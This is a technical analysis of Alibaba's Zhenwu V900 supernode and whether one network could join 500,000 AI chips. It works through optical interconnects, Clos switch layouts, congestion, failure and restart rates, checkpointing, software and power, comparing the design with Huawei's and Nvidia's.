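In *卡位超节点关键环节，曦智科技SNPO硅光芯片首次亮相云栖大会*, an article promoting an optical chip supplier, 杨 (2026) explained why Chinese companies tend to start with NPO while leading foreign ones mostly start with CPO. North American companies often control their whole scale-up system, so being tied to one design is less of a problem for them. Most Chinese chipmakers depend on partners, have limited access to advanced manufacturing, and want to avoid the losses from combining optics and chips in one package.

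Alibaba's version is called SNPO, for scale-up NPO. Its module measures about 18 by 43 millimetres and carries 3.2 Tbps over 32 lanes, according to 看点时报. One type uses silicon photonics with a separate laser and draws up to 26 watts, and the other has small built-in lasers and draws up to 10. Both fit the same socket, which can also take a copper connection for short distances. If all of a V900's traffic left the chip as light, 1,024 chips would need 1,536 modules at the chip end and as many at the switches. Together, the modules would draw roughly 30 to 80 kilowatts, depending on the type.

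Eight organisations founded the SNPO project: the Open Data Center Committee (ODCC, a Chinese industry group), Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, and the component makers 立讯科技 (Luxshare), 纳真科技, 羲禾科技 and 赛丽科技. 曦智科技 (Lightelligence), the supplier in 杨's article, is not a founder but has made a chip to the specification. Suppliers have more reason to invest than if Alibaba were the only customer, because Baidu and Tencent may also buy. Huawei, which is not a founder, is promoting a 12.8 Tbps module through the Optical Internetworking Forum, an international standards group, so China may end up with two competing designs.

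### How it compares with Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei (2026) announced "the industry's first NPO-based SuperPoD" (SuperPoD is its name for a supernode) five days before Alibaba presented the AL64 as the first server with SNPO. The Ascend 960 supernode, sold as the Atlas 960E, can join 4,096 chips. It uses 5,500 optical units, called Hi-ONE, which carry 7.2 Tbps each and replace 48,000 plug-in modules. Huawei said this saves more than 550 kilowatts.

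In the table, the V900's supernode has 1,024 chips. Pooled memory is the number of chips multiplied by the memory per chip, except for the Ascend 960, where the figure is Huawei's own.

| Supernode | Chips | Link speed per chip | Pooled memory | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu M890 | 64 | 0.8 TB/s | 9.2 TB | on sale since August |
| Zhenwu V900 | 1,024 | 1.2 TB/s | 221 TB | announced, due early 2027 |
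| Ascend 950 | 1,024 | 1.7 TB/s | not published | in commercial use |
| Ascend 960 | 4,096 | 2.2 TB/s | up to 1 PB | announced, first chips due early 2027 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 13.4 TB | in use |

A supernode of 1,024 V900s would have about 1.23 PB/s of total link bandwidth, less than the 1.72 PB/s Huawei lists for the 1,024-chip Ascend 950 supernode it already sells. Huawei's supernode may still be slower overall, because the V900 is probably faster at arithmetic. Huawei also has more experience with large supernodes. By September, it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes based on the older Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

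Huawei's plans also show that announced maximums can shrink. In 2025, Huawei said that the Atlas 950 would join 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 would join 15,488. The versions it presented in 2026 join up to 1,024 and 4,096, respectively. It had also planned 2 TB/s of link bandwidth for each Ascend 950, about a fifth more than the finished supernode's total bandwidth implies per chip.

Nvidia joins far fewer chips but gives each one faster links. The GB200 NVL72 connects its 72 chips with copper inside a single rack, which avoids the cost and failures of optics. The links on Nvidia's Rubin chips are three times as fast as the V900's. A few dozen chips sharing a layer would therefore exchange results faster on Nvidia's rack, while a V900 supernode could hold a much larger model without using the scale-out network.

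If Alibaba's claim that the V900 triples the M890's performance applies to training, the V900 also has half as much link bandwidth per operation, so a model layer split across chips in the same way would spend a larger share of its time exchanging data between them.

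## How could one network join 500,000 chips?

The 500,000-chip limit depends on the scale-out network, which joins supernodes into a cluster. Wu Jiesheng, head of elastic computing at Alibaba Cloud, said on 22 September that the next supernodes would use a cluster design with 200 petabits per second (Pbps) of bandwidth and 6 microseconds of latency, according to IT168's *加快云上超节点算力规模化供给，阿里云超节点Q4将开新服* (2026). 网易 gave the same two figures. Alibaba does not appear to have published the network's name, layout or switch chips, so any account of how it works has to start from these figures and Alibaba's earlier High-Performance Networks (HPN).

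The network may be the Token Performance Network (TPN), a concept that Alibaba Cloud vice-president Cai Dezhi introduced at a Chinese computing conference. But TPN may also be a separate project. Network Intelligence Research Center's *How Alibaba Cloud’s AI‑Era Network Designs Redefine Data‑Center Architecture* describes it as a network for inference and notes that its detailed specifications are not public.

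### What the figures imply

200 Pbps / 500,000 chips = 400 Gbps, or 50 GB/s, per chip

The 200 Pbps is probably the total one-way bandwidth of the chips' links to the scale-out network, since it works out to 400 Gbps per chip, a standard Ethernet speed. If Alibaba counted both directions, each chip could send only 200 Gbps. The figure can't include the links inside the supernodes, because 500,000 V900s at 1,200 GB/s each would total 4,800 Pbps.

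HPN 7.0, the network Alibaba described in 2024, already gave each chip 400 Gbps, so the new network's advance is in the number of chips it joins. If the middle estimate of the V900's speed is right, each V900 would have less network bandwidth relative to its computing speed than an Nvidia H100 on the older network.

T-Head makes its own network card, the Panmai 920. The card uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read and write another's memory without involving the other's processor. 快科技's *阿里云真武M890超节点新增中卫可用区，单集群可达十万卡* (2026) reported on 7 December that Alibaba Cloud has put the card in the M890 supernodes at its new site in Zhongwei. One 400 Gbps card per V900 would match the 200 Pbps total, but 快科技 did not give the Panmai 920's speed.

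The 6-microsecond latency limits the cluster's physical size. Light travels about 1,200 metres through glass fibre in that time, and the switches and network cards take up much of it. The whole cluster would have to be on one site, probably with cable runs of a few hundred metres at most. Alibaba has not said whether the figure is a maximum, an average or a best case, or whether it applies when the network is busy.

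### Which traffic has to stay inside the supernode

A V900 can probably send about 600 GB/s inside its supernode, 12 times the 50 GB/s it would have outside. The ratio is similar for Nvidia's 72-chip rack, at about ten according to Alibaba Cloud's *Scale‑up x10 Drives a New Wave of AI Compute Cluster Network Architecture*.

The table continues the earlier example, in which 8 chips take 3.3 milliseconds to do one layer's arithmetic for 8,192 tokens. The row for experts assumes that each chip handles 1,024 tokens and sends each one to 8 experts on other chips. The last row assumes a 10-trillion-parameter model with each copy spread over 1,000 chips.

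| Traffic | How often | Sent per chip | Time inside | Time outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a layer | every layer | 470 MB | 0.8 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Sending tokens to experts | every layer | 268 MB | 0.45 ms | 5.4 ms |
| Passing results to the next set of layers | once per set | 17 MB | 0.03 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Averaging gradients | once per step | 40 GB | 67 ms | 800 ms |

Layer splitting has to stay inside a supernode, because between supernodes its traffic would take almost three times as long as the arithmetic. Traffic between experts should stay inside too, and a supernode of about a thousand chips has room for many experts. Passing results between sets of layers takes little time within or between supernodes.

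Averaging gradients has to use the scale-out network, because a copy of this model fills about one supernode. Whether 0.8 seconds is a problem depends on how long a step takes. Suppose that the model uses 500 billion of its parameters for each token and that a batch contains 100 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, two on the way up through the layers and four on the way back:

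Operations per step: 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰

Time at 40% of the cluster's estimated peak: 3 × 10²⁰ / 2.7 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 seconds

Averaging the gradients would take up about 42% of each step if the chips did it all after the arithmetic. Software can hide much of that time by starting to average the top layers' gradients while the chips are still working on the lower layers. A larger batch would also help, up to a point.

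Huawei's simulations produced a similar figure for a cluster of 100,000 chips, a fifth of the size. At that scale, communication may take more than 40% of training time and utilisation is often below 30%, according to 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026). Huawei uses these numbers to sell its UnifiedBus network, which it says raises utilisation at that size from 20% to 35%, the article reports.

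### Building a large network from small switches

No switch has 500,000 ports, so engineers arrange many switches in layers. They call this a Clos network, after Charles Clos, who worked out the principle for telephone exchanges in the 1950s.

Take switches with k ports each. In a two-layer network, every switch in the lower layer uses half its ports for chips and the other half for links to the upper layer. Each upper switch has one link to every lower switch, so there can be k lower switches, each with k/2 chips:

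Two layers: k × k/2 = k²/2 chips

A third layer joins many such groups. Each group now has to keep half of its upper switches' ports free for links to the third layer, so it holds only (k/2)² chips, but there can be k groups:

Three layers: k × (k/2)² = k³/4 chips

In both cases, the links between layers have as much total capacity as the links to the chips, so all the chips can send at full speed at once if the traffic spreads evenly over the links.

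The number of ports on a switch depends on how finely engineers divide its chip's capacity. A 51.2 Tbps switch can have 128 ports of 400 Gbps. Cai and Mukherjee describe such a switch, which Alibaba has for links between data centres, in *eCore Network Architecture and Whitebox Evolution of Alibaba’s Service-Oriented DCI Network*. The same capacity could also provide 512 ports of 100 Gbps. Each AI chip would then split its 400 Gbps link into four and connect each part to a separate network, called a plane. Four planes need four sets of switches, but each plane can reach far more chips than a single network with 400 Gbps ports.

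| Switch capacity | Port speed | Planes | Ports per switch | Chips with two layers | Chips with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6 Tbps | 400 Gbps | 1 | 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 25.6 Tbps | 200 Gbps | 2 | 128 | 8,192 | **524,288** |
| 51.2 Tbps | 400 Gbps | 1 | 128 | 8,192 | **524,288** |
| 51.2 Tbps | 100 Gbps | 4 | 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |
| 102.4 Tbps | 100 Gbps | 4 | 1,024 | **524,288** | 268 million |

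Three of these layouts reach 524,288 chips, just above Alibaba's limit of 500,000. The extra 5% of ports could be spares or connect storage. The closeness of the two numbers suggests that Alibaba's figure is the rounded capacity of a Clos network, although the company has not confirmed this.

### Two layers or three?

Two layers of switches would be cheaper than three because they need three fifths as much switching capacity. Connecting 524,288 chips would take 6,144 switches of 102.4 Tbps in two layers, or 20,480 of 51.2 Tbps in three. A third layer also doubles the total capacity needed in the links between switches, most of which need an optical module at each end. With two layers, data between distant chips passes through three switches instead of five.

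The 6-microsecond figure slightly favours two layers. If each switch takes 0.7 microseconds and the two network cards take 2 microseconds together, they add up to 4.1 microseconds with two layers and 5.5 with three. The remaining time allows for about 380 metres of fibre with two layers, but only 100 with three. However, the switch and card times are rough assumptions, and slightly faster equipment would make three layers workable.

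The supply of switch chips may favour a three-layer network. A two-layer network of this size needs switch chips with 1,024 ports, which are at the top end of the market. NVIDIA describes its 102.4 Tbps switch system, Spectrum-6, as having twice the capacity of the previous generation. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud showed a 102.4 Tbps device made from four Chinese chips of 25.6 Tbps, but this is not equivalent to one large switch. Each chip has at most 256 ports of 100 Gbps, enough to connect 32,768 AI chips in two layers. With three layers and two planes, the same Chinese chips could connect 524,288 AI chips.

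*UB-Mesh* (2025) proposes an alternative to a Clos network, a full mesh in several dimensions, in which each node links directly to every other node that shares a grid line with it. For example, a four-dimensional grid with 27 nodes per line would hold 531,441 nodes, each with 104 links. But dividing 400 Gbps among 104 links leaves less than 4 Gbps for each, so such a network suits traffic that stays mostly among neighbours.

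### HPN 7.0: 15,000 chips in two layers

Alibaba faced the same choices in its earlier networks. Its HPN 7.0 network uses two layers of switches to join about 15,000 chips in one group, called a pod. Alibaba's engineers presented it in 2024 at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, and *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account in Chinese.

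Each server in HPN 7.0 has eight AI chips, and each chip has a network card with two 200 Gbps ports. The ports connect to different switches in the lower layer, so if one switch fails, the chip loses half its bandwidth but stays connected. Earlier designs also paired switches, but synchronised them through a cable, and a fault there could disable both. Such faults caused more than 40% of Alibaba's serious network failures over three years. HPN 7.0 removed the cable and made the two switches look like one device to the server.

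The first chip in every server connects to one pair of switches, the second chip to another pair, and so on. A pair serves 128 chips, so eight pairs serve 1,024. When chip 1 in one server has data for chip 2 in another, it first passes the data to chip 2 in its own server over the fast internal links. The data then needs to cross only one switch.

The upper layer consists of two separate planes, one for each port of the network card. According to Zhai and colleagues, the planes double the size of the pod from about 4,000 chips to 8,000. The last step, to 15,000, came from giving up bandwidth above the pod. The links from the upper layer to the core switches, which join pods together, have only one fifteenth of the capacity of the links below. This fits switches with 128 ports of 400 Gbps, 120 facing down and 8 facing up:

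120 lower switches per plane × 128 chips = 15,360 chips

Zhai and colleagues justified this by noting that no training job at Alibaba needed more than 10,000 chips, so one pod was enough for even the largest. They estimated that the design cut the cost of building the network by about 30%.

A single job on 500,000 chips would have to cross many pods, but slower links between pods would not necessarily make it impractical. If those links had one-fifteenth of full bandwidth, each chip would have about 3.3 GB/s to chips in other pods. If every copy of the model averaged its gradients separately with all the others, the exchange could take up to 12 seconds, instead of 0.8 on a full-speed network. But the 15 copies in each pod can first average among themselves, and the pods then exchange only the results. Each chip would send about 2.6 GB between pods, which would take 0.8 seconds, and the exchange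 inside the pod would take roughly as long again. The averaging would therefore take about twice as long as on a full-speed network, but the upper switches would cost far less.

A single network can join 500,000 chips without providing full bandwidth between all of them. The 200 Pbps total applies to the links at the chips, and the links higher up in the network could have less capacity.

### HPN 8.0 and the million-chip figure

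Alibaba Cloud introduced HPN 8.0 in September 2025 as a network for up to 100,000 chips. By August 2026, the specifications 钟 reported listed 130,000, along with a looser figure of a million. A limit of only 500,000 is odd for a newer network.

The million most likely includes several clusters joined by lower-bandwidth links. HPN 7.0 is a precedent. China Daily (2024) said it could connect more than 100,000 chips, about seven times the 15,000 in a pod, and a million is about eight times 130,000. In both cases, the smaller number may be the chips with full bandwidth to one another, and the larger number all the chips that the core switches can reach.

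If so, the 500,000 should be compared with the 130,000. The table of layouts supports this reading, because two layers of 512-port switches join 131,072 chips, very close to HPN 8.0's limit. Doubling the ports to 1,024 quadruples the total to 524,288. Both of Alibaba's numbers would then come from the same two-layer design with successive generations of switch chips. The evidence is only two rounded numbers, though, and three layers of 128-port switches fit the 500,000 equally well.

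Other possible reasons are less technical. Alibaba may have set the V900's limit at a size it could plausibly sell, or the million may only have been a loose ambition. Rivals quote similar limits. Huawei says one UnifiedBus cluster can hold a million AI processors, and NVIDIA says its newest Ethernet switches connect "hundreds of thousands of GPUs".

### Congestion

A network with enough total capacity can still be slow if too much traffic takes the same link, which is likely during training. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary cloud computing creates many steady connections, which together usually use less than 20% of a network card's capacity. In training, each AI chip has only a few dozen connections. The chips compute for a while, then all send data at once, and traffic on each card jumps to 400 Gbps.

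Switches normally choose between equally good paths with a hash, a formula that turns a connection's addresses into an apparently random number. This spreads millions of small connections evenly, but not a few large ones. If a switch assigns 8 large connections to 8 links at random, the chance that each gets its own link is 8!/8⁸, or 0.24%. Two connections that share a link each run at half speed, and because every chip waits for the last result, a single collision can double the time for the whole exchange.

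Zhai and colleagues measured the effect while training a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On a conventional network, one port of a network card received about three times as much traffic as the other. The queue of data waiting for the busier port reached 267 kilobytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for the other. At 200 Gbps, 267 kilobytes take almost 11 microseconds to clear, longer than the 6 microseconds Alibaba says a trip across its new network takes. Congestion can therefore add more delay than an extra layer of switches.

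The separate planes in HPN 7.0 removed most of this imbalance. Data that leaves through a card's first port stays in the first plane and arrives at the destination's first port, so the sender can balance the load by using both ports equally. The average queue fell to 20 kilobytes, or 0.8 microseconds of delay.

Servers in HPN 7.0 can also predict which path the switches' hash will assign to each connection, so they open several connections that share no links. They count the bytes still waiting on each connection and send the next message on the one with the fewest. To find these paths, a server searches at most 60 links, compared with 2,304 combinations in a common three-layer design. This is another reason to prefer two layers for 500,000 chips. With two layers of 1,024-port switches, a server would have 512 upward links to search in each plane, while three layers of 128-port switches would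 have 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations.

Training one of Alibaba's own models on more than 2,300 chips became 14.9% faster when the company moved the job from its previous network to HPN 7.0. Some of that gain came from needing only three groups of servers for the job instead of 19. The number of chips in the test was less than 0.5% of the 500,000 that the new network is supposed to join.

Choosing paths well doesn't help when many chips send to the same destination. If eight chips each send 400 Gbps to a ninth that can receive only 400 Gbps, the data has to queue or the senders have to slow down. Mixture-of-experts models can cause this when many tokens go to the same expert, which is another reason to keep that traffic inside the supernode.

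Separate jobs on the same network can also slow each other down. Across some of Alibaba's production clusters, 36.3% of jobs, using 51% of the chips, had to compete for links at some point. When Zhai and colleagues ran two jobs on the same switches, each training step of the larger one took 1.70 seconds instead of 1.53. Alibaba's scheduler, Crux, addresses this by giving priority to jobs that do the most computation for each second of communication. In a two-week test on more than 2,000 chips, utilisation was 62% with Crux, compared with 39% to 49% with other schedulers.

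### The "wide-area supernode"

Wu Jiesheng also said that the design would evolve towards "wide-area supernodes" (广域超节点), according to IT168. He did not define the term. "Wide-area" normally describes networks between cities, whereas chips in a supernode share memory and exchange data in a fraction of a microsecond. Light takes 500 microseconds to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre, more than 3,000 times the M890 supernode's limit of 150 nanoseconds. A chip waiting that long for memory in another city would be idle nearly all the time.

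A 500,000-chip cluster more realistically means a group of supernodes at several sites that can work on one job. Fast traffic would stay within each site, and the sites would exchange only data that can tolerate delay, such as averaged gradients. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres.

Slides that Alibaba Cloud (2026) presented in March show it preparing for more traffic between clusters. Joining ten HPN 7.0 clusters takes 380 blocks of 65,536 addresses, but the older internet protocol, IPv4, reserves only 273 such blocks for private networks. Alibaba Cloud therefore moved its AI computing to the newer IPv6, which has far more addresses. The move also let it drop an older method of separating customers' traffic, which added a microsecond of delay and reduced training throughput by 1% on 1,000 chips.

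AI traffic between regions had been losing packets because it shared links with other data. To fix this, Alibaba Cloud had servers label each packet with the type of service it needs. The long-distance network can then send RDMA traffic along a dedicated path and put less urgent data on cheaper ones.

Distance also makes congestion harder to control. When a sender is 100 kilometres away, a round trip takes about a millisecond. At 400 Gbps, the sender transmits another 50 megabytes before it can respond to a blockage, almost 200 times the worst queue in Alibaba's GPT-3 test. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) proposes separate buffers for this problem. Alibaba has not said publicly whether its wide-area design would use them, or whether chips at other sites would count towards the 500,000. Those chips would not count if the 6-microsecond latency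 applies to the whole cluster.

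## Has Alibaba run a cluster near this size, and what fails as clusters grow?

Alibaba does not appear to have reported a training job anywhere near 500,000 chips. Its largest cloud cluster of M890 supernodes "can reach" 100,000 chips, but it is unclear how many it contains today. In ordinary training, one broken chip stops all the others, so a 500,000-chip run would probably stop every few minutes. A faster network doesn't solve this problem.

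### The M890 clusters in Ulanqab and Zhongwei

Alibaba Cloud began renting out M890 supernodes in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in August 2026. A second site opened in Zhongwei, Ningxia, on 7 December. In September, IT168 called the service the "first domestic 100,000-card supernode cluster in the cloud" (translated), which suggests that 100,000 chips were already in place. But when the Zhongwei site opened, 快科技 reported only that a single cluster "can reach" (可达) 100,000 chips. Neither report gives the number of chips at either site.

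The clusters probably grow as chips arrive. An Alibaba Cloud employee said at Apsara that the company builds supernodes whenever it has chips for them (叶, 2026, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*). T-Head's delivery total of 560,000 chips doesn't help much in estimating the clusters' size. The total dates from April (IT之家, 2026, *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈*), before the M890 launched, so most of those chips must have been older models.

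Even a full cluster of 100,000 chips would not show that one training job can use them all. The best-documented work on the M890 supernodes is inference for Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. More than a hundred business customers joined in the first month or so. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 TB, about a quarter of the memory in one 64-chip supernode. A 100,000-chip cluster could therefore run more than 1,500 separate copies, one on each supernode. The copies would hardly need to communicate, and a fault in one would leave the rest working.

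The carmaker XPeng has moved the training of its driving models from GPUs to a Zhenwu cluster, according to 量子位's *亮出“中国最强AI芯片”还不够，平头哥又甩出一手开源* (2026). In August the head of Alibaba's data centres, Wang Zhaoyang, said that almost every chip was busy training models or producing tokens. Neither statement includes the size of a job, and nor does Wu's November remark about the next Qwen model. In 2024 no training job at Alibaba needed more than 10,000 chips. A run on all 500,000 V900s would use 50 times that number, though Alibaba's jobs have probably grown since 2024.

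### How often would 500,000 chips fail?

Meta published unusually detailed failure figures for Llama 3, a language model it trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, then:

Time between interruptions: 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

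Time per chip: 3.1 × 16,384 ≈ 50,700 hours, or almost six years

Time between interruptions with 500,000 chips: 50,700 / 500,000 ≈ 0.1 hours, or 365 seconds

Even if each chip were fairly reliable and interrupted a run only once in six years, half a million of them would cause an interruption about every six minutes.

Newer figures from Meta fall on both sides of this estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job of about 32,000 GPUs, and estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. That is almost three times the rate expected from scaling up the smaller job's figure, so failures may grow faster than the number of chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept a 9,600-GPU job productive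 for up to 97% of the time over three months.

The last column of the table scales each failure rate to 500,000 chips, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Job | Chips | Useful time | Time between failures at 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | up to 97% | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | 6 minutes |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | 10 minutes |
| Meta, estimate | 100,000 | 44% | 3.6 minutes |

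Some evidence points to more frequent failures. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta. At that rate, a cluster of 500,000 chips would have a failure about every minute. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures as typical for a single GPU, which would mean a failure every 10 to 12 minutes in a cluster that size, before counting faults in cables, servers and software.

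All these figures come from Nvidia chips or from GPUs in general. The V900 has no reliability record yet, and its supernode adds thousands of optical modules that can also fail.

### What saving progress costs

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. After a failure it goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often means less work to repeat but more time spent saving. If a save takes C seconds, the software saves every T seconds, and a failure comes every M seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

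C/T + T/(2M)

The second term has a 2 because the average failure comes halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

With a failure every 365 seconds and 5 seconds per save, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 365), or about 60 seconds. The cluster would lose 8% of its time to saving and another 8% to repeated work, about a sixth in total. A cluster the size of Llama 3's would need the same 5-second save only every five and a half minutes, and would lose 3% of its time.

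Five seconds is already fast for saving a checkpoint of a very large model. A checkpoint doesn't need the gradients, so it takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 140 TB for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Writing that to storage in 5 seconds would require 28 TB/s.

Alibaba Cloud's EasyCkpt tool avoids most of this wait by saving in stages and doing much of the work while the chips keep computing. Alibaba Cloud says this cuts the lost computing time to nearly zero. The tool uses servers' idle memory, which is usually much larger than the model's state. It can also recover from copies of the model on other machines, so a server failure does not destroy the only recent copy.

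If the chips in a 500,000-chip cluster divided one checkpoint among themselves, each would copy only 280 MB, so saves could be very quick. If training paused for 1 second per save instead of 5, the best interval between saves would be 27 seconds and the loss would fall from 17% to 7%. With a pause of 0.1 seconds, the loss would be about 2%.

### Why restarting is the bigger problem

The formula leaves out restart time, which can be much longer than the time to save a checkpoint. Software has to notice the failure, find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect all the chips and load the checkpoint. In one restart described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), loading the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed training step.

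Salpekar and colleagues measured these delays on up to 98,000 H100s. Requesting new chips from Meta's private cloud took up to five minutes, though keeping spares ready cut this sharply. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's own modified communication software. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, versus about 20 seconds for a normal step. In total, a restart took up to 10 minutes, which would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

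With 500,000 chips and a failure every six minutes, a cluster that took 10 minutes to restart would usually fail again before it resumed work.

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of providing spares, as used on the US supercomputer Aurora. Each run starts with extra servers, and one is automatically swapped in after a failure. In a V900 cluster, each supernode would need its own spares, because a chip from another supernode could exchange data with its new group only over the much slower scale-out network. If a copy of the model used 1,000 of a supernode's 1,024 chips, the other 24 could serve as spares, which would set aside 2.3% of the cluster's chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, each supernode would have an interruption about every two days.

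### Restarting only the failed part

A better way to limit the damage is to keep the other copies of the model training. Meta's method, which Salpekar and colleagues call FT-HSDP, restarts only the copy that contains the failed chip, while the remaining copies average their gradients without it. When the repaired copy is ready, it fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. It then applies the same update as the others, so their parameters match.

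In Meta's test, 98,000 GPUs held 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. After Meta deliberately stopped one copy, the other 11 resumed in about three minutes. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that, with a failure every 18 minutes, resuming this way would raise the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80%. They also reported a delay of about 100 seconds when the repaired copy rejoined, which the calculation seems to leave out. Including it would lower the share to about 72%. They expect to cut the three-minute pause to about one and a half minutes by fixing a software bug and a delay in the system that smooths changes in power use.

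Temporarily dropping copies means some training steps use less text. To test whether this harms the model, Meta trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three copies at once. Training fluctuated more for a time, but the final results were about the same. It is uncertain whether this holds for a model a thousand times larger.

The table applies these methods to a 500,000-chip cluster with a failure every 365 seconds. The last three rows assume 500 copies of the model and a 10-minute repair for each failed copy.

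| Method | Time lost to saves and repeated work | Time lost to stopping | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everything in 10 minutes | – | all | almost none |
| Restart everything in 1 minute, 5-second saves | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| Restart everything in 1 minute, 1-second saves | 7% | 16% | 76% |
| Restart one copy, others stop for 3 minutes | little | 49% | 50% |
| Restart one copy, others stop for 90 seconds | little | 25% | 75% |
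| Restart one copy, others stop for 10 seconds | little | 3% | 97% |

In the last three rows, repairs account for little of the lost time, because on average fewer than 2 of the 500 copies would be out of action. The loss depends mainly on how long the healthy copies wait. Meta's software waited 60 seconds before it treated a chip that had stopped responding as failed, and at this size that wait alone would waste a sixth of the cluster's time.

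Another approach is to have several groups of chips do the same work, so that training can continue if one group fails. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this on up to 600,000 GPUs and found that their method cut training time by 40–50% compared with plain duplication. But it needs two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates, so 500,000 chips would do the useful work of about 170,000 to 250,000.

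### Evidence from Chinese chips

Published recovery times for Chinese chips are far too long for a 500,000-chip run. CTyun, the cloud service of state-owned China Telecom, says that on a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese chips, its software detects five types of fault within 1 minute, locates them within 5 and resumes training within 15. The accompanying test script divides a model across 256 × 4 × 9 = 9,216 chips, and its data format suggests that they are Huawei's. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of that size would fail about every five and a half hours, so losing 15 minutes each time would take up less than 5% of the running time.

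*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes faster recovery for inference on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode. At first, a single failure forced a whole group of chips to restart. Huawei then separated the chips that read users' prompts from those that generate answers, so that one set could fail without the other failing too. Later it let the generating chips continue with fewer expert groups when one chip failed. Training is harder to protect this way because all copies of the model have to stay synchronized.

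### Errors that don't stop the run

A faulty chip sometimes keeps running but produces wrong numbers. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it can damage the model before anyone notices. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Llama 3's rate per chip, a 500,000-chip run would have three or four such interruptions a day.

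These errors take far longer to trace than an ordinary crash. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now finds faulty servers by running identical calculations on individual servers and comparing the results. Software can catch the most obvious errors by checking for invalid numbers, as the Aurora team does, but this check misses wrong numbers that look plausible.

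### T-Head's software

The software that runs on the chips can also waste time by crashing or by using them inefficiently. Zhenwu chips use T-Head SAIL, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. SAIL connects the chips to PyTorch and other common tools for building models. IT之家 lists five layers: drivers and the software that starts work on the chips, programming languages, compilers, libraries of fast routines, and tools for developers.

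On 18 July 2026, T-Head announced at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that it was making SAIL open source. Outside developers can use the source code to find and fix bugs themselves (杨, 2026, *平头哥开源AI软件栈T-Head SAIL 已全面兼容主流AI生态*). Huawei had already opened CANN, its equivalent for Ascend chips, in 2025, according to TNW's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC*.

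T-Head is releasing the software in stages, and some of the parts most relevant to a huge training run come late. By 23 September it had opened its version of PyTorch, a tool for converting existing code, and several libraries for faster computation. 量子位 reported that it had not yet opened PCCL and DeepEP-for-sail, which handle communication between chips, or some of its debugging and monitoring tools. Alibaba's own engineers can presumably use all of these already, but outsiders can't yet check how well the communication software would handle failures.

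T-Head says that SAIL supports more than 260 training and inference frameworks and that adapting it to a mainstream framework takes less than 7 days on average. TNW applied the seven-day figure to AI frameworks in general, but IT之家 limits it to inference, so it is little help in estimating how long a large training job would take to move.

Moving a model also doesn't guarantee that it will run well. After XPeng moved its training, its engineers had to find bottlenecks and rework parts of the software, although 钟 wrote in August that customers could switch to the M890 without changing their code. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had the main frontier models running on the 810E and M890 by September, but was still working on balancing the load between experts.

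Some faults appear only at full size, even in mature software. Meta didn't find the bug that added 45 seconds to its recovery time until it tested 98,000 GPUs, and it could run that test only once. It had caught other problems earlier by simulating the cluster on ordinary processors. In one simulation, the step that determines which copies of the model are healthy took 9 seconds, and Meta reduced it to 0.7. Alibaba could test SAIL the same way before it has 500,000 V900s, but simulation would not reveal faults in the code that runs on the chips themselves.

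## How much power would it need, and where could it stand?

A cluster of 500,000 V900s would probably need 0.6 to 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, including cooling. The middle of that range, 0.9 GW, is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alibaba runs several gigawatts of data centres in total, but it does not appear to have announced a single site of this size.

### From one chip to a gigawatt

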